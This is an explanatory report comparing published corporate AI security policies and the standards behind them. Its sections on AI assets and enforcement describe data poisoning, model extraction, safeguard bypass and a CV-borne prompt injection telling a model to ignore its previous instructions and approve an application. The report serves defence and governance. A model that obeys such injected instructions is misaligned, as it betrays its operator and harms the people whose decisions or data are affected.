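# Corporate AI security policies: what they require and whether they are enforced

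## What a corporate AI security policy is and what it protects

A corporate AI security policy is a set of binding internal rules for protecting a company's AI systems and the data they handle. It may be a separate document, but it is often part of a wider AI or cybersecurity policy. The policies that large companies publish commonly make three commitments: to design security into every AI project from the planning stage; to protect models, training data and outputs from tampering and leakage; and to vet the outside companies that supply AI. The policies state each commitment in a sentence or two, but carrying it out requires further documents, people assigned to the work and many software settings.

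### From the policy to the control

Companies write their security rules in layers. At the top, a board or senior executive issues a policy that sets out aims, scope and responsibilities. Because policy is broad, *An Introduction to Information Security*, a 2017 handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), places more detailed documents beneath it. Standards fix the technologies or settings that everyone must use. Guidelines give advice where a single rule would not suit every system. Procedures list the steps for a particular task, such as opening a user account and giving it the right privileges. Controls sit below all of these and are the specific technical or organisational measures that carry out a clause.

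Suppose a policy commits a company to protecting its training data from tampering. A standard might allow only named engineers to change the files and require them to log in with a second proof of identity. A procedure would describe how the administrator should add an engineer to the list and when to remove one. The control is the setting on the storage system that prevents anyone else from changing the files.

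Outsiders usually see only the high-level policy, because companies tend to keep their standards and procedures internal. If a published policy lacks detail about a control, that is therefore weak evidence that the control is missing. The absence of penalties is also weak evidence that none exist, because according to NIST a high-level policy does not normally list them and may instead authorise separate compliance structures that do. A well-phrased policy also does not prove that anyone has written the standards and procedures that should support it.

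A company's rules on AI are often spread across an AI policy, a cybersecurity policy and a supplier code. One reason is that most of what protects an AI system also protects ordinary software, so a company that already has rules on passwords, backups and incident response has little reason to write them again. The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) treats AI security as a subset of cyber security. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, part of a project to adapt the institute's general catalogue of controls to AI, describes managing AI risk with methods similar to those used for any software.

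New technology raises questions that the older document leaves open, such as whether staff may paste a customer's letter into a chatbot. The NIST handbook recommends an "issue-specific" policy for such cases, which the company should review regularly because the technology changes. One of its examples is a policy on unofficial software, which the organisation has not approved, bought or screened. Shadow AI, the use of AI tools for work without the company's approval, is a recent form of the same problem.

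An internal policy binds employees but not outside firms, so the company writes a separate code for suppliers and makes it a term of the contract. Different departments tend to manage the two documents. The National Law Review's account of a draft NIST profile on AI and cybersecurity lists teamwork among legal, privacy, procurement and security staff as one of the main themes. Without that teamwork, both documents can omit the same duty. For example, the AI policy may leave suppliers to the procurement office, while the supplier code, written before the company bought AI, has no question on whether a provider trains its models on customers' prompts. Procurement staff may miss the gap because, according to the NIST handbook, they lack the technical expertise to guarantee that a product meets security expectations.

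### Builders, adapters and users

The promises a company can sensibly make depend on which parts of an AI system it holds. A builder trains its own model. An adapter builds an application on a model from an AI provider, an outside company that supplies AI. The adapter either trains the model further on its own data (fine-tuning) or adds its own instructions, documents and software. A user buys a finished tool for its staff. Large companies are often all three, and the UK government code allows for one organisation holding several roles.

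| Role | What the company can protect | What lies beyond its reach |
|---|---|---|
| Builder | Training data, model files, the computers that train and run the model | Public data before the company collects it; flaws in outside software it builds on |
| Adapter | Its instructions to the model, connected documents, fine-tuning data, the application's permissions | The provider's model files and original training data; weaknesses in the model itself |
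| User | Staff accounts, what staff type in, how they use the answers | The inside of the tool; the provider's handling of data, except through settings and contract terms |

Microsoft, as a seller, divides security duties in a similar way. A customer that builds its own models on Microsoft's cloud must secure those models and their data, and one that builds a custom application must secure the application and its use. A customer that only buys Copilot, Microsoft's ready-made assistant, has fewer duties, but it must still manage how people use the service and secure the data they put in or get out.

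The adapter is in an awkward position because it answers to its customers for a system whose core it cannot inspect. *US-UK Guidelines for secure AI system development* (2023), issued by the American and British cyber security agencies CISA and NCSC, says that companies building in an outside component typically lack the visibility or expertise to judge its risks, so the provider should take responsibility for security further down the supply chain. Where the provider cannot remove a risk, it should tell its customers what they are accepting and how to use the component securely.

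Industry bodies have since divided the work more finely. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* describes the alliance's matrix, which divides 247 control objectives among five roles, from cloud provider to AI customer. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), whose contributors include Cisco, IBM, Meta and Anthropic, published its *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) in May 2026, with five layers and one responsible party for each component. CoSAI's *Who's Responsible When AI Goes Wrong* (2026) works through a case in which an attacker talks a customer-service chatbot past its safeguards and obtains personal data from a connected database. The model provider is responsible for the model's known susceptibility to such attacks and for documenting it. The platform provider is responsible for the protections in the infrastructure,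 and the application developer for the safeguards, input checks and limits on data access. The company that deployed the chatbot is responsible for the decision about which data it could reach.

An adapter that both develops and deploys the application takes on the last two shares. This is more responsibility than a buyer might expect from the 2023 guidelines, and model providers helped write the framework that assigns it. The division is still realistic for data access, which only the adapter can restrict. It isn't binding until the parties put it in a contract.

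Insurance is a realistic setting for an adapter. The *Generative AI Market Survey* (2026) from EIOPA, the EU's insurance and pensions supervisor, covered 347 insurers in 25 countries and found that nearly two-thirds already used generative AI, though most were still at the proof-of-concept stage. The law firm DLA Piper explains in *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* that insurers tend to buy standard tools for general needs and develop their own applications on third-party or open-source models for core processes.

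A hypothetical insurer builds a claims assistant on an outside provider's language model. It connects the assistant to its policy wordings, past claim files, and the letters and invoices that claimants send in. When a claims handler asks a question, the software finds the relevant passages and sends them to the model, which writes an answer.

### What can go wrong with an AI asset

An AI asset is anything an AI system depends on that needs protection. CISA and NCSC count models, data, user feedback, prompts, software, documentation and logs as AI assets. Logs of what people typed into an assistant can be as sensitive as the files the assistant uses.

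Security specialists sort the possible harms under three headings. Confidentiality means that only people with permission can see the asset, whether it is a model file or a claimant's medical report. Integrity means that nobody has improperly altered the asset and that the system works towards its owner's ends. Availability means that the people entitled to use the system can do so when they need it; an attacker might, for example, flood it with requests that take an unusual amount of computing. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks that NIST published, use the same division but write "privacy" where most of the security field writes "confidentiality". The draft controls in NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* also aim at these three properties. (The project had "AI" in its name until October 2026, when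 NIST changed it to comply with an executive order.)

Data poisoning is an attack on integrity, and sometimes on availability. The attacker alters the data a model learns from so that the model later behaves as the attacker wants. Vassilev and colleagues describe how attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to try to mislead its spam filter, which kept learning from new messages, into letting later malicious emails through. Builders carry most of this risk, and adapters take on some of it when they fine-tune. The UK government code warns that developers are likely to discover poisoned data only after training, if at all, so it requires them to record where public training data came from. A false document in the claims assistant's files is not data poisoning if the model only reads the document and does not learn from it.

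Such a document can, however, carry a prompt injection, which is text placed in a model's input that makes it follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C's December 2025 article for the NCSC, gives the example of a recruiter's tool that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the application, and the model may do so. This injection is "indirect" because the attacker doesn't use the system; in a "direct" one, the attacker is the person typing. At the insurer, a repair invoice could contain a similar hidden line.

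Prompt injection works because a language model receives the operator's instructions and the material to be processed as one run of text, and predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all of it. Nothing inside the model reliably separates commands from data. Engineers fixed SQL injection, a similar attack on databases, by sending commands and data separately. David C argues that prompt injection may never have an equivalent fix, and that designers should instead limit what a model can do when an attack succeeds. If that is right, a company can honor a policy that restricts the assistant's access and permissions, but not one that promises to prevent prompt injection.

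Model extraction means copying a model's abilities by collecting its answers. ASD's ACSC, the Australian government's cyber security centre, gives the hypothetical example of a competitor that queries an insurance company's quotation model often enough to build a replica, and so benefits from the model without the cost of developing it. Vassilev and colleagues report that an attacker cannot make an exact copy but can sometimes make a different model that performs about as well. Limiting the number of queries helps, although a determined attacker with enough resources can get round the limits.

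An intruder can steal a model's files without sending it any queries. Someone who steals an administrator's password, for example, might download the weights, the numbers that training produced. The thief then has the original model and can study it for further weaknesses. Access restrictions and strong login checks protect against this, but a query limit does not. Our insurer cannot prevent the theft of its provider's model because the files are on the provider's computers.

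Prompts can also leak data without an attacker. A claims handler who pastes a claimant's medical report into a public chatbot for a summary has given the report to another company. ASD's ACSC cautions that such information may enter the provider's training data and affect answers to people outside the organisation. Outputs can leak data too. In November 2023, researchers showed that asking ChatGPT to repeat one word forever made it output pieces of its training data, including personal information. An assistant connected to company files can leak data more simply, by drawing its answer from a file the user has no right to open.

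### The five levels of enforcement

Suppose the insurer adopts a clause against that last kind of leak, under which the assistant may draw only on claim files that the handler asking the question is allowed to open. Whether the insurer "enforces" the clause depends on five separate facts.

1. The clause exists in writing.
2. It has an owner and a procedure: a named person answers for it, and staff know what to do.
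3. Its control is running: the software checks the handler's permissions before it fetches a file.
4. The company detects breaches of the clause and acts on them.
5. Harm falls as a result: fewer files reach the wrong people than would have done without the clause.

NIST asks assessors of security controls to judge how far each control is implemented correctly, operates as intended and produces the desired outcome. A control can be implemented correctly but fail on the other two criteria.

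Putting a clause into practice takes more money and staff time than writing it. In the European insurance survey, EIOPA (2026) found that 49% of the companies had a dedicated AI policy, up from a quarter in 2023, but DLA Piper notes that far fewer had comprehensive AI governance. Even when a clause has an owner and a procedure, the control may not work. The insurer's project team may have switched off the permission check during testing and forgotten to restore it, or the check may cover the main archive but miss a folder connected later. Confirming that the control works requires inspecting or testing the live system.

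A control can be running and still miss breaches without anyone noticing. For example, a filter that blocks known attack phrases will keep reporting the attempts it stops while letting through an attacker who words the instruction differently. To detect this, the company must log what the assistant does and have someone read the logs. It must then repair the fault or deal with the person responsible. The NIST handbook points out that employees may break a rule because nobody trained them in it, so discipline is not always the right response.

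Reduced harm is the hardest of the five to establish. A company may punish every breach it finds but miss the serious ones, or staff may switch to private accounts that it cannot monitor. A fall in reported incidents could mean better protection, poorer detection or fewer attacks. The provider may also have fixed its model, in which case the insurer's clause did not cause the fall. To distinguish these explanations, an investigator would need incident figures from before and after the control was introduced, with detection unchanged, or from comparable companies that never adopted it.

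## What published company policies say, clause by clause

Companies publish their AI rules in very different forms. The board of Iberdrola, a Spanish electricity company, first approved its *Policy on the Responsible Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025) in May 2022 and last amended it on 16 December 2025. Konecta, a group that runs customer service for other companies, has a board-approved *Artificial Intelligence Management and Governance Policy* that took effect the same day. Unipol's *Policy on the development and responsible use of artificial intelligence* (2025) is an extract, dated 7 August 2025, from the Italian insurer's longer internal policy. Enel's *Artificial Intelligence Policy* summarizes the Italian electricity company's rules in a few pages and names the internal documents that contain the details. AXA's *Responsible Usage of Artificial Intelligence*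 is a web page that lists the French insurer's principles and some of the bodies that oversee them.

Smaller firms' policies vary just as much. Vermeg, which makes software for financial firms, sets specific rules for staff and AI providers in its *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026). The *Artificial intelligence policy* of Arup, an engineering firm, and the *Responsible AI Policy* of IDEC Group, a Japanese maker of industrial controls, are short lists of aims. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, adopted its *AI Policy* in April 2026.

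These nine texts are a self-selected sample, because each company decides whether to publish its policy and how much of it. Companies with weak rules have little reason to publish them, and those with detailed rules may withhold whatever would help an attacker. All five large groups are European, so they are a poor guide to how large American or Asian companies write their rules. Even a complete and well-drafted policy shows only that a clause exists in writing, which is the first level of enforcement.

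### The clauses side by side

In the table, "not in public text" means the published document has no rule on the point, though an internal document may have one. "Not required" means the document mentions the point but leaves it optional, usually with the word "may".

| Organisation | Scope | Approving body | Security by design | Models and data | Outputs | Outside providers | AI register | Monitoring | Review interval | Sanctions |
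|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enel | Whole group | Executive management | Risk screening of each digital project with AI | Models and datasets inside the cybersecurity perimeter | Verification; labels on synthetic content where relevant | Document check and risk assessment before purchase | Not in public text | Deployed models, for drift and unintended behaviour | Not in public text | Not in public text |
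| Iberdrola | Parent company; principles guide the rest of the group | Board | Resilience to attack ("shall endeavour") | Security mechanisms ("shall have"); data integrity ("endeavour") | Not in public text | Not in public text | Not in public text | Supervision and audit; continuous checks on tool use not required | At least yearly | Not in public text |
| Unipol | Italian group companies; principles only abroad | Not in public text | Robust model design, validation and testing | Safeguards for personal data; quality rules for high-risk systems' datasets | Explainability; prevention of harmful content | Within the policy's scope; rules not in public text | Yes, group-wide | Automated, throughout the lifecycle | Not in public text | Discipline possible, not required |
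| Konecta | All group companies, plus suppliers and contractors | Board | "Appropriate" cybersecurity measures | Protection of personal and business information; traceable data and models | Verification and moderation in every use case | Must adopt equivalent security practices | Not in public text | Every use case | "Periodically" or when necessary | Discipline required |
| AXA | Group entities worldwide | Not in public text | "Appropriate level" of security; privacy from the outset | "Appropriate" data governance | Documentation of AI-supported decisions | Same "appropriate level" for systems it selects | Not in public text | Regular assessment of language models | Not in public text | Not in public text |
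| Arup (smaller firm) | All operations | Group board | General aim of "sufficient" security | Secure handling of data | Human responsibility for outputs | Approved systems only | Not in public text | Management of systems over time | Yearly | Not in public text |
| IDEC Group (smaller firm) | Whole group | Not in public text | Safeguards to "help ensure" security | Data governance; staff protect confidential information | Not in public text | Not in public text | Not in public text | Ongoing, for AI-related risks | Not in public text | Not in public text |
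| Vermeg (smaller firm) | All departments and subsidiaries | Executive management | Not in public text | No client data in public tools; no retention by approved tools | Human review before use | Assessment before adoption; reassessment not required | Yes, for approved tools | Access to tools | Yearly or on major change | Discipline possible, not required |
| ENISA (public body) | Staff, contractors and working groups | Not in public text | Secure development environment for its own tools | Bans on classified and sensitive inputs | Human verification; no direct copying | Authorised tools only | Not in public text | Record of prompts "where applicable" | "Bi-annually" | Not in public text |

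Every organisation has some rule on security or data, but only two mention an AI register, which lists a company's AI systems with their owners, data and risk levels. Unipol describes a group-wide IT platform for each system's technical documentation, which the proposing department must keep up to date. Vermeg records its approved tools in a register of application risks. A company without such a list would struggle to apply its other clauses because it could not tell which systems they cover. Enel presumably keeps records of the projects it screens, so the gap in its row is probably there because its public text is short.

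### How far a group policy reaches

Iberdrola's published AI policy applies only to the parent company. Its principles "must inform" what the other group companies do, but those companies write their own rules, and the listed ones that hold the group's businesses in particular countries have extra autonomy. For joint ventures that it manages, the parent commits only to promoting rules in line with its own. A household that buys electricity from one of the subsidiaries will therefore not find that company's AI rules in the published policy.

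Unipol's full policy binds group companies that have registered offices in Italy and develop or use AI. Those abroad follow its fundamental principles and adopt a consistent policy of their own. Konecta's policy has the broadest stated scope, covering every group company in every country. Each company must turn it into internal rules that its own governing body approves. Where rules conflict, the strictest provision prevails, or the one that best protects fundamental rights, safety or the public interest.

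Several texts also name an owner, which is part of the second level of enforcement. Iberdrola's IT division works through a security committee, writes the procedures and reports regularly to the audit and risk committee. The owner is the chief information officer at Arup, the information security team at Vermeg and the legal department at Konecta, where information security staff are among the reviewers. Enel has created new roles, the "AI Hero" and the "AI Risk Referent", but its public text does not explain how their duties differ. Naming an owner does not show that the owner has the staff and authority to do the work.

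### What the security clauses protect

These policies mostly commit companies to plan for privacy, rather than security, from the start. AXA builds data privacy and data governance into its AI projects "from the outset", but its security clause specifies no stage. Enel likewise promises privacy by design and by default throughout the AI lifecycle. In a companion document, *Cyber Security*, it extends the phrase to security and expects suppliers to respect both. Privacy probably dominates because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has required data protection by design since 2018, so companies already had the wording and procedures.

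Privacy and security overlap, but one does not guarantee the other. The insurer's claims assistant might collect only the personal data it needs and still follow an instruction hidden in a repair invoice.

Some organisations consider security early in an AI project. Enel screens each digital project that involves AI and sends some of them on to a deeper risk assessment. ENISA requires anyone who wants to use AI in a new way to state the purpose, data sources, expected output, recipients and tool, and to attach a risk assessment and any security requirements. A form like this makes someone think about security before the tool is in use, which a general promise of robustness does not.

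The broadest clause on models and data is also Enel's. The company places "models, datasets and supporting infrastructures" inside its cybersecurity perimeter, the set of systems its security rules and monitoring cover, and applies preventive, detective and corrective controls to them. The same round-the-clock team that responds to other attacks on the company would handle the theft of a model file. With this clause, Enel doesn't have to write a separate rule for each kind of asset.

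The companion cybersecurity text does not mention AI, so an outsider cannot tell which of its measures already cover models. General controls such as access restrictions also do not protect against a malicious document that the model has permission to read.

Other clauses protect less, or protect something different. Konecta commits to protecting the information of customers, employees and other stakeholders from misuse, loss, alteration and unauthorised access, but only its general principle of robustness covers the model itself. Unipol has similar safeguards for personal data. For high-risk systems, it also calls for datasets that are relevant, representative and as free of errors as possible, which is the wording of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI. This quality rule should catch careless mistakes, but it may miss deliberate poisoning because an attacker will try to make the altered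 records look normal.

None of the eight companies names data poisoning, prompt injection or model extraction in its public text. Iberdrola comes nearest, with a clause on unauthorised attempts to access its systems or "alter their use or performance". Such general wording still applies when attacks change, but it does not specify what a project team should test. The team must find that list in an internal standard, if one exists.

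The policies' rules on outputs mainly require checking and labelling. Vermeg requires a person to review AI-generated material before it goes into code, documents or messages. Enel requires staff to verify outputs and, where relevant, to label synthetic content visibly. Unipol monitors generative systems to prevent harmful, violent, misleading or illegal content. These rules are sensible for accuracy and honesty, but they do little to stop an answer from leaking confidential information.

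None of the company texts limits the assistant to files that the person asking may open, as the hypothetical insurer's clause does. Konecta defines an AI use case partly by who uses it and what type of information they can access, but attaches no explicit duty to that part of the definition. Vermeg grants access to AI tools by job role, but this rule does not limit what a permitted user can get out of them.

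### Outside providers and the missing section

The opening pages of Unipol's published extract list the subjects of the policy, including monitoring, training, and "the selection and management of Third Parties". The extract has sections on monitoring and training but none on third parties. Its list of definitions also omits the term, although the capital letters suggest that the full policy defines it. The rules on third parties are presumably in the unpublished part. Unipol also cites DORA, the EU law on digital resilience in finance, which has its own requirements for technology suppliers. The missing section therefore probably doesn't mean that Unipol ignores its AI providers, but nobody outside the company can judge how strict its rules are.

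Iberdrola's policy has no clause on AI providers, and this omission is harder to interpret because the board published the whole text. The policy does commit the company to "due diligence mechanisms" for AI systems during their life cycle, which could include checks on suppliers. Staff must also follow each tool's terms of use, but that protects the provider more than the company. Iberdrola may well cover providers in its purchasing rules.

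Konecta will require third parties that develop, supply or implement AI to adopt "equivalent governance, ethics and security practices". The clause is clear about whom it covers, but its standard is loose because suppliers must match principles that themselves specify only "appropriate" cybersecurity measures. Unless the contract added specific requirements, a supplier would be hard put to fail that standard, and Konecta would have difficulty proving a failure.

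Vermeg, a smaller firm, has the most exact provider clause. It must assess a provider's capabilities, data protection and security before adopting any AI tool, and if the assessment finds significant gaps, the tool "shall not be approved". Approved tools must not store confidential information or use what staff enter to train models, which Vermeg can ensure only through settings and contract terms. Vermeg keeps its assessment checklist internal, so outsiders cannot tell what counts as a significant gap. Enel also blocks purchases until it has checked the supplier's documents and completed a risk assessment.

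Arup and ENISA allow only AI systems that they have authorised. ENISA makes an exception for research and learning, for which people may use free tools and personal accounts. The exception is practical, since the agency cannot stop staff from looking things up, but it means that some prompts about its work will go to providers with which it has no contract. For those prompts, the agency's only protection is its rules on what people may type in.

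### Firm and hedged commitments

How binding a clause is depends on its verb and on what the verb applies to. Drafters of technical standards use "shall" for a requirement, "should" for a recommendation and "may" for a permission. Companies use the same words in their policies, but not always with these meanings. Translation adds some uncertainty. Konecta, for example, gives the Spanish version of its policy precedence over all others.

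Iberdrola's security clause makes one firm commitment and two weaker ones. The company "shall endeavour to ensure" that its AI systems resist attack and keep running. It "shall have" hardware, technical and software mechanisms to protect them against alteration, misuse or unauthorised access, but the same sentence commits it only to "endeavour to ensure" the integrity of the data that the systems store or transmit.

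Iberdrola's promise of resilience requires it to make a genuine attempt to stop attackers, so the company could still have complied if one got through. The promise to have security mechanisms is firmer, and an auditor could check whether they exist. But it doesn't say how good they must be, so a single weak filter would satisfy the wording.

Hedging is reasonable where nobody can guarantee the result, as with preventing prompt injection. Iberdrola's hedge on data integrity is harder to justify, because access restrictions, backups and checks for altered files are long-established controls that it could have promised to run.

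A policy can also recommend testing without requiring it. LTG's *AI Policy* (2026), from a workplace-learning company, says that personnel "should" use audits and risk assessments to test their machine-learning models. It also says the company "should" test for fairness, performance and drift, the gradual change in a model's behaviour or accuracy, before and after deployment. In technical standards, "should" marks a recommendation, so on that reading a team that skipped the tests would not have broken the policy. The weaker wording is harder to justify here than in a clause about defeating attackers, because a company controls whether it runs tests.

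Adjectives can also weaken a commitment. AXA states without qualification that it develops, selects and uses AI systems that meet an "appropriate level" of security, but an outsider could not show a breach without knowing what level AXA considers appropriate. Enel mostly describes its controls in the present tense, as things that already exist. These descriptions sound firmer than promises and would mislead readers if untrue, but they do not tell any particular employee what to do.

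Staff generally have firmer duties than the company. Iberdrola staff "must" use corporate AI tools for professional purposes and on an approved device, while the company mostly commits only to trying. IDEC Group "requires" employees to protect confidential information but uses "strives" and "aims" for its own commitments. Firm rules for employees are practical because an employer can supervise and discipline them. A company may also be reluctant to publish an absolute promise that customers or courts could hold against it, though this reason does not appear in any of the policies.

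ENISA's policy has the firmest wording of the nine, but that wording can be hard to apply. The policy bans EU classified information from AI tools altogether. Its next rule bans sensitive information, including contract and procurement material and most personal data. A later section, however, allows sensitive information in the European Commission's own internal language models. Someone who read only the rules on inputs would follow a stricter policy than the agency has.

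ENISA also says that people must "never directly replicate" AI output in public documents, emails or any other communication, even when the tool has only proofread or translated the text. To detect a breach, someone would have to compare staff messages with the tools' answers. The agency asks people to keep a record of their prompts, but only "where applicable", and does not mention keeping the answers. ENISA also requires a human check before publication, a less absolute rule that would be easier to follow and to verify.

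### Monitoring, review and discipline

The companies use "monitoring" for different activities. Enel watches deployed models for drift, degradation and unintended changes in behaviour. Vermeg watches who has access to its AI tools. Konecta requires records of the data, models and decisions involved in every use case, so that auditors or forensic investigators can reconstruct what happened. Each kind of monitoring would miss problems that another would catch. For example, a drop in accuracy might reveal a damaged model, but not a claims handler who had copied a medical report into a private chatbot.

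Unipol uses automated tools to track each system against performance measures, and it checks that the people using a system match the entries in its register. The register check could reveal an employee who uses a registered system without authorisation, but it would not reveal shadow AI, because a tool that nobody has reported is not in the register. Unipol relies on training for that risk and warns staff that unapproved systems may disclose confidential data.

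Review intervals matter because the tools change quickly. Iberdrola, Arup and Vermeg commit to a review every year. Konecta commits only to reviewing "periodically", and ENISA's "bi-annually" can mean twice a year or every two years. A record of past amendments is better evidence of review than a promised interval. Iberdrola's policy gives the dates of its first approval and latest amendment, which at least proves that the board revisited it.

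Only three of the nine texts mention discipline. Konecta has the firmest wording, under which breaches "will be subject to" disciplinary measures. Its employees and third parties can report suspected breaches confidentially at any hour. Unipol and Vermeg say only that discipline "may" follow, and Unipol ties it to national collective labour agreements, which limit what an employer can impose. The other six organisations may well set out their penalties in internal documents.

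The discipline clauses are also narrower than they look. Unipol's clause covers breaches of the rules on *using* AI systems. It would plainly apply to an employee who opened an unauthorised chatbot, but less clearly to a manager who approved a poorly protected system. Konecta's policy also covers suppliers, but the company would need a contractual remedy against them.

### Why the texts resemble one another

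The policies differ in detail but share much of their structure and some of their wording. Much of this overlap comes from the law. ENISA reproduces the AI Act's definition of an AI system, and Unipol's definition is almost identical. Iberdrola and Konecta paraphrase it, including the reference to predictions, recommendations and decisions that influence "physical or virtual environments". Enel and Konecta both list practices that the Act prohibits, such as social scoring.

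The same law can also lead companies to adopt different rules because their businesses differ. ENISA and Iberdrola avoid high-risk AI as a general rule but allow exceptions. Unipol, an insurer, would find that difficult because the Act classifies AI used for individual risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance as high-risk. It plans for such systems and requires its chief executive to sign an assessment of their effect on fundamental rights.

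European law cannot be the whole explanation. The *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use Policy* (2025) of Trellix, an American cybersecurity company, has sections close to those on the European list, covering legal compliance, transparency and accountability, privacy and security, bias and fairness, human review, and training. The AI principles of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, are an older common source. Iberdrola aligns its policy with the OECD's recommendation on AI, and Arup uses the OECD's definition of AI.

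Companies that rate others on environmental, social and governance (ESG) matters may also influence AI policies. S&P Global, a financial-data company, sends thousands of companies an annual questionnaire, the Corporate Sustainability Assessment, and scores their answers. An affiliate uses the scores to maintain certain stock indices, which gives companies a reason to care about their scores. *AI adoption is soaring but few companies are measuring its impact*, by Hüsing and Almtoft, describes a voluntary question on AI policies in the 2024 assessment. To count, a policy had to cover at least one of four subjects: data privacy, cybersecurity, bias, and the identification of AI-generated content. Just over a third of the companies that answered had an AI policy or AI rules within another policy.

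S&P then proposed to require public rather than private evidence for its question on responsible AI policies in all industries, according to Anthesis' *Proposed Changes to the 2026 S&P Global Corporate Sustainability Assessment* (2026), a consultancy's summary of S&P's consultation. The policy would have to be public and endorsed by the board or executive management. In a companion question, S&P would ask about a responsible AI programme and whether a third party had verified the company's AI management system.

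Three S&P Global documents support the general direction of this change, but none gives the final rule for the AI question, so as far as they show, the requirement for public evidence is still a proposal. *How to access and interpret your CSA results* says that S&P may start requiring companies to disclose information publicly to earn any points once a topic enters regulation or disclosure becomes widespread in an industry. *Methodology Updates CSA 2026* lists the questions deleted for the year, none of which concerns AI. *CSA Participation Cycle 2026* refers companies to an online portal for the detailed evidence requirements.

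Enel's text closely matches the proposed questions. It has parts headed "Policy" and "Program", and it states that executive management has endorsed the policy. It covers cybersecurity, human oversight of sensitive decisions, transparency about outputs, and a ban on manipulative AI, all subjects that Anthesis lists. The "Program" part ends with a management system open to external verification. Given this match, Enel probably wrote or arranged the document with S&P's questionnaire in mind.

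That is still an inference from resemblance, and the two could share a source. Hüsing and Almtoft note that the OECD principles also reflect the four subjects in S&P's 2024 question, and the ban on manipulative AI is in the AI Act. S&P's AI question cannot have been the original cause in at least one case, because Iberdrola's board approved its first AI policy two years before the 2024 assessment. The case for influence would be much stronger if successive versions of Enel's document showed that the two-part structure appeared only after S&P circulated its proposal.

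Other raters also use public documents, so it is easier to show why companies publish their policies than to show any effect on the wording. ISS STOXX's *Non-Public Information (NPI) Policy* (2026) states that the firm bases its analyses primarily on public information, including the policies that companies disclose. Just Intelligence's *Responsible AI Data Points* describes plans to track how America's largest companies deploy AI for rankings in 2027, using only public disclosures.

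These incentives favour short policies with little detail. Under the proposal Anthesis describes, a company could satisfy the policy question with a short, endorsed text that covers at least one of the listed subjects. Publishing the access rules for its training data would not improve its answer and might help an attacker. S&P Global says, however, that it tends to start with simple questions about a new topic, such as whether a policy exists, and to ask for targets and results later.

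## Security by design: what the standards ask of an AI project

The published policies promise security by design, meaning protection planned from the start, but give little detail about what a project team must do. Companies can find that detail in a series of official documents, published between 2023 and 2025, that build on one another.

### From guidelines to a European standard

Cyber security agencies from 18 countries endorsed NCSC and CISA's *Guidelines for secure AI system development* in November 2023. In its launch statement, the NCSC repeated a warning from its chief executive, Lindy Cameron, about the dangers of retrofitting security into AI systems. The guidelines divide a system's life into four phases: design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance. They mostly describe a well-run project in the present tense, addressing the reader as "you", so a team cannot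 easily tell which practices are essential and which are desirable.

SiliconANGLE's *Cross-government cybersecurity best practices announced for safer AI development* (2023) described the guidelines as a "curious collection of common sense suggestions". That description fits much of the text, but some of the advice would not be obvious to a company new to AI. For example, under the guidelines, teams should treat a model file from an outside source as untrusted code, because loading it could let an attacker run a program on the company's computers.

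The UK government built its January 2025 code on these guidelines. It added a fifth phase, end of life, and marked each provision as a requirement ("shall") or a recommendation ("should"). The code is voluntary, so even its requirements bind only organisations that choose to follow it.

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025) keeps nearly all of the British wording. ETSI, a European standards body, first published the text as a technical specification in April 2025 and adopted it as a European Standard that December. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to endorse it and withdraw any conflicting national standards. The Estonian edition, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), took effect on 31 December 2025, and its catalogue entry lists no related EU directive or regulation. Companies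 can therefore ignore the standard unless a customer writes it into a contract, and following it does not necessarily satisfy the AI Act.

These documents are good evidence of what experts think a project should do. When the UK government consulted on its plan in 2024, 80% of respondents endorsed it, and support for the individual principles ranged from 83% to 90%. But respondents were judging a proposal, so their support doesn't show whether the principles work in practice. The guidelines, the code and the standard don't compare attacks on projects that followed the rules with attacks on projects that did not, or count how many companies comply.

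The *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, which the UK government commissioned from security architect John Sotiropoulos, gives examples of how to meet each provision but leaves verification to standards bodies and the certification industry. ETSI has a separate specification for assessing systems against its standard.

### The five phases

The ETSI standard has 72 numbered provisions under 13 principles; 49 provisions contain at least one "shall", and the other 23 contain only recommendations. Most provisions apply to particular roles. A developer creates or adapts a model or system, a system operator deploys and maintains it, and a data custodian controls permissions for the data the model or system needs. Our hypothetical insurer, which builds its claims assistant on an outside model, is both developer and system operator. The custodian is whoever controls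 access to its claim files.

| Phase | Provisions with a "shall" | Main requirements | Main recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 18 of 26 | Train staff for their roles; document the need for the system and its risks; analyse threats; limit the system's permissions; assess outside components and providers | Allow for human oversight; make outputs easy for people to assess; review the threat analysis regularly |
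| Development | 22 of 31 | Keep an inventory of assets; separate development from live systems; prepare incident and recovery plans; record where public training data came from; test before release | Use independent security testers; log changes to the system's instructions; check that outputs do not expose private features of the model |
| Deployment | 4 of 5 | Tell users how the system uses and stores their data; explain its limits and likely failures | Support users and other affected people during and after an incident |
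| Maintenance | 3 of 8 | Supply security updates where possible; plan for cases where no update is possible; log system and user actions | Analyse the logs; watch for changes in behaviour; retest after major updates |
| End of life | 2 of 2 | Involve the data custodian; securely delete data and settings | None |

The standard's wording is weakest in the maintenance phase. An operator must log what the system and its users do, but the standard only recommends analysing the logs. The insurer could therefore comply without noticing the breaches recorded in its logs.

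The design phase has a similar gap. Developers and operators must analyse threats, but the standard only recommends that they include attacks specific to AI, such as data poisoning. The standard also offers little to claimants, whose medical reports and invoices are at stake. They don't use the assistant, and the only provision on affected outsiders recommends supporting them after an incident.

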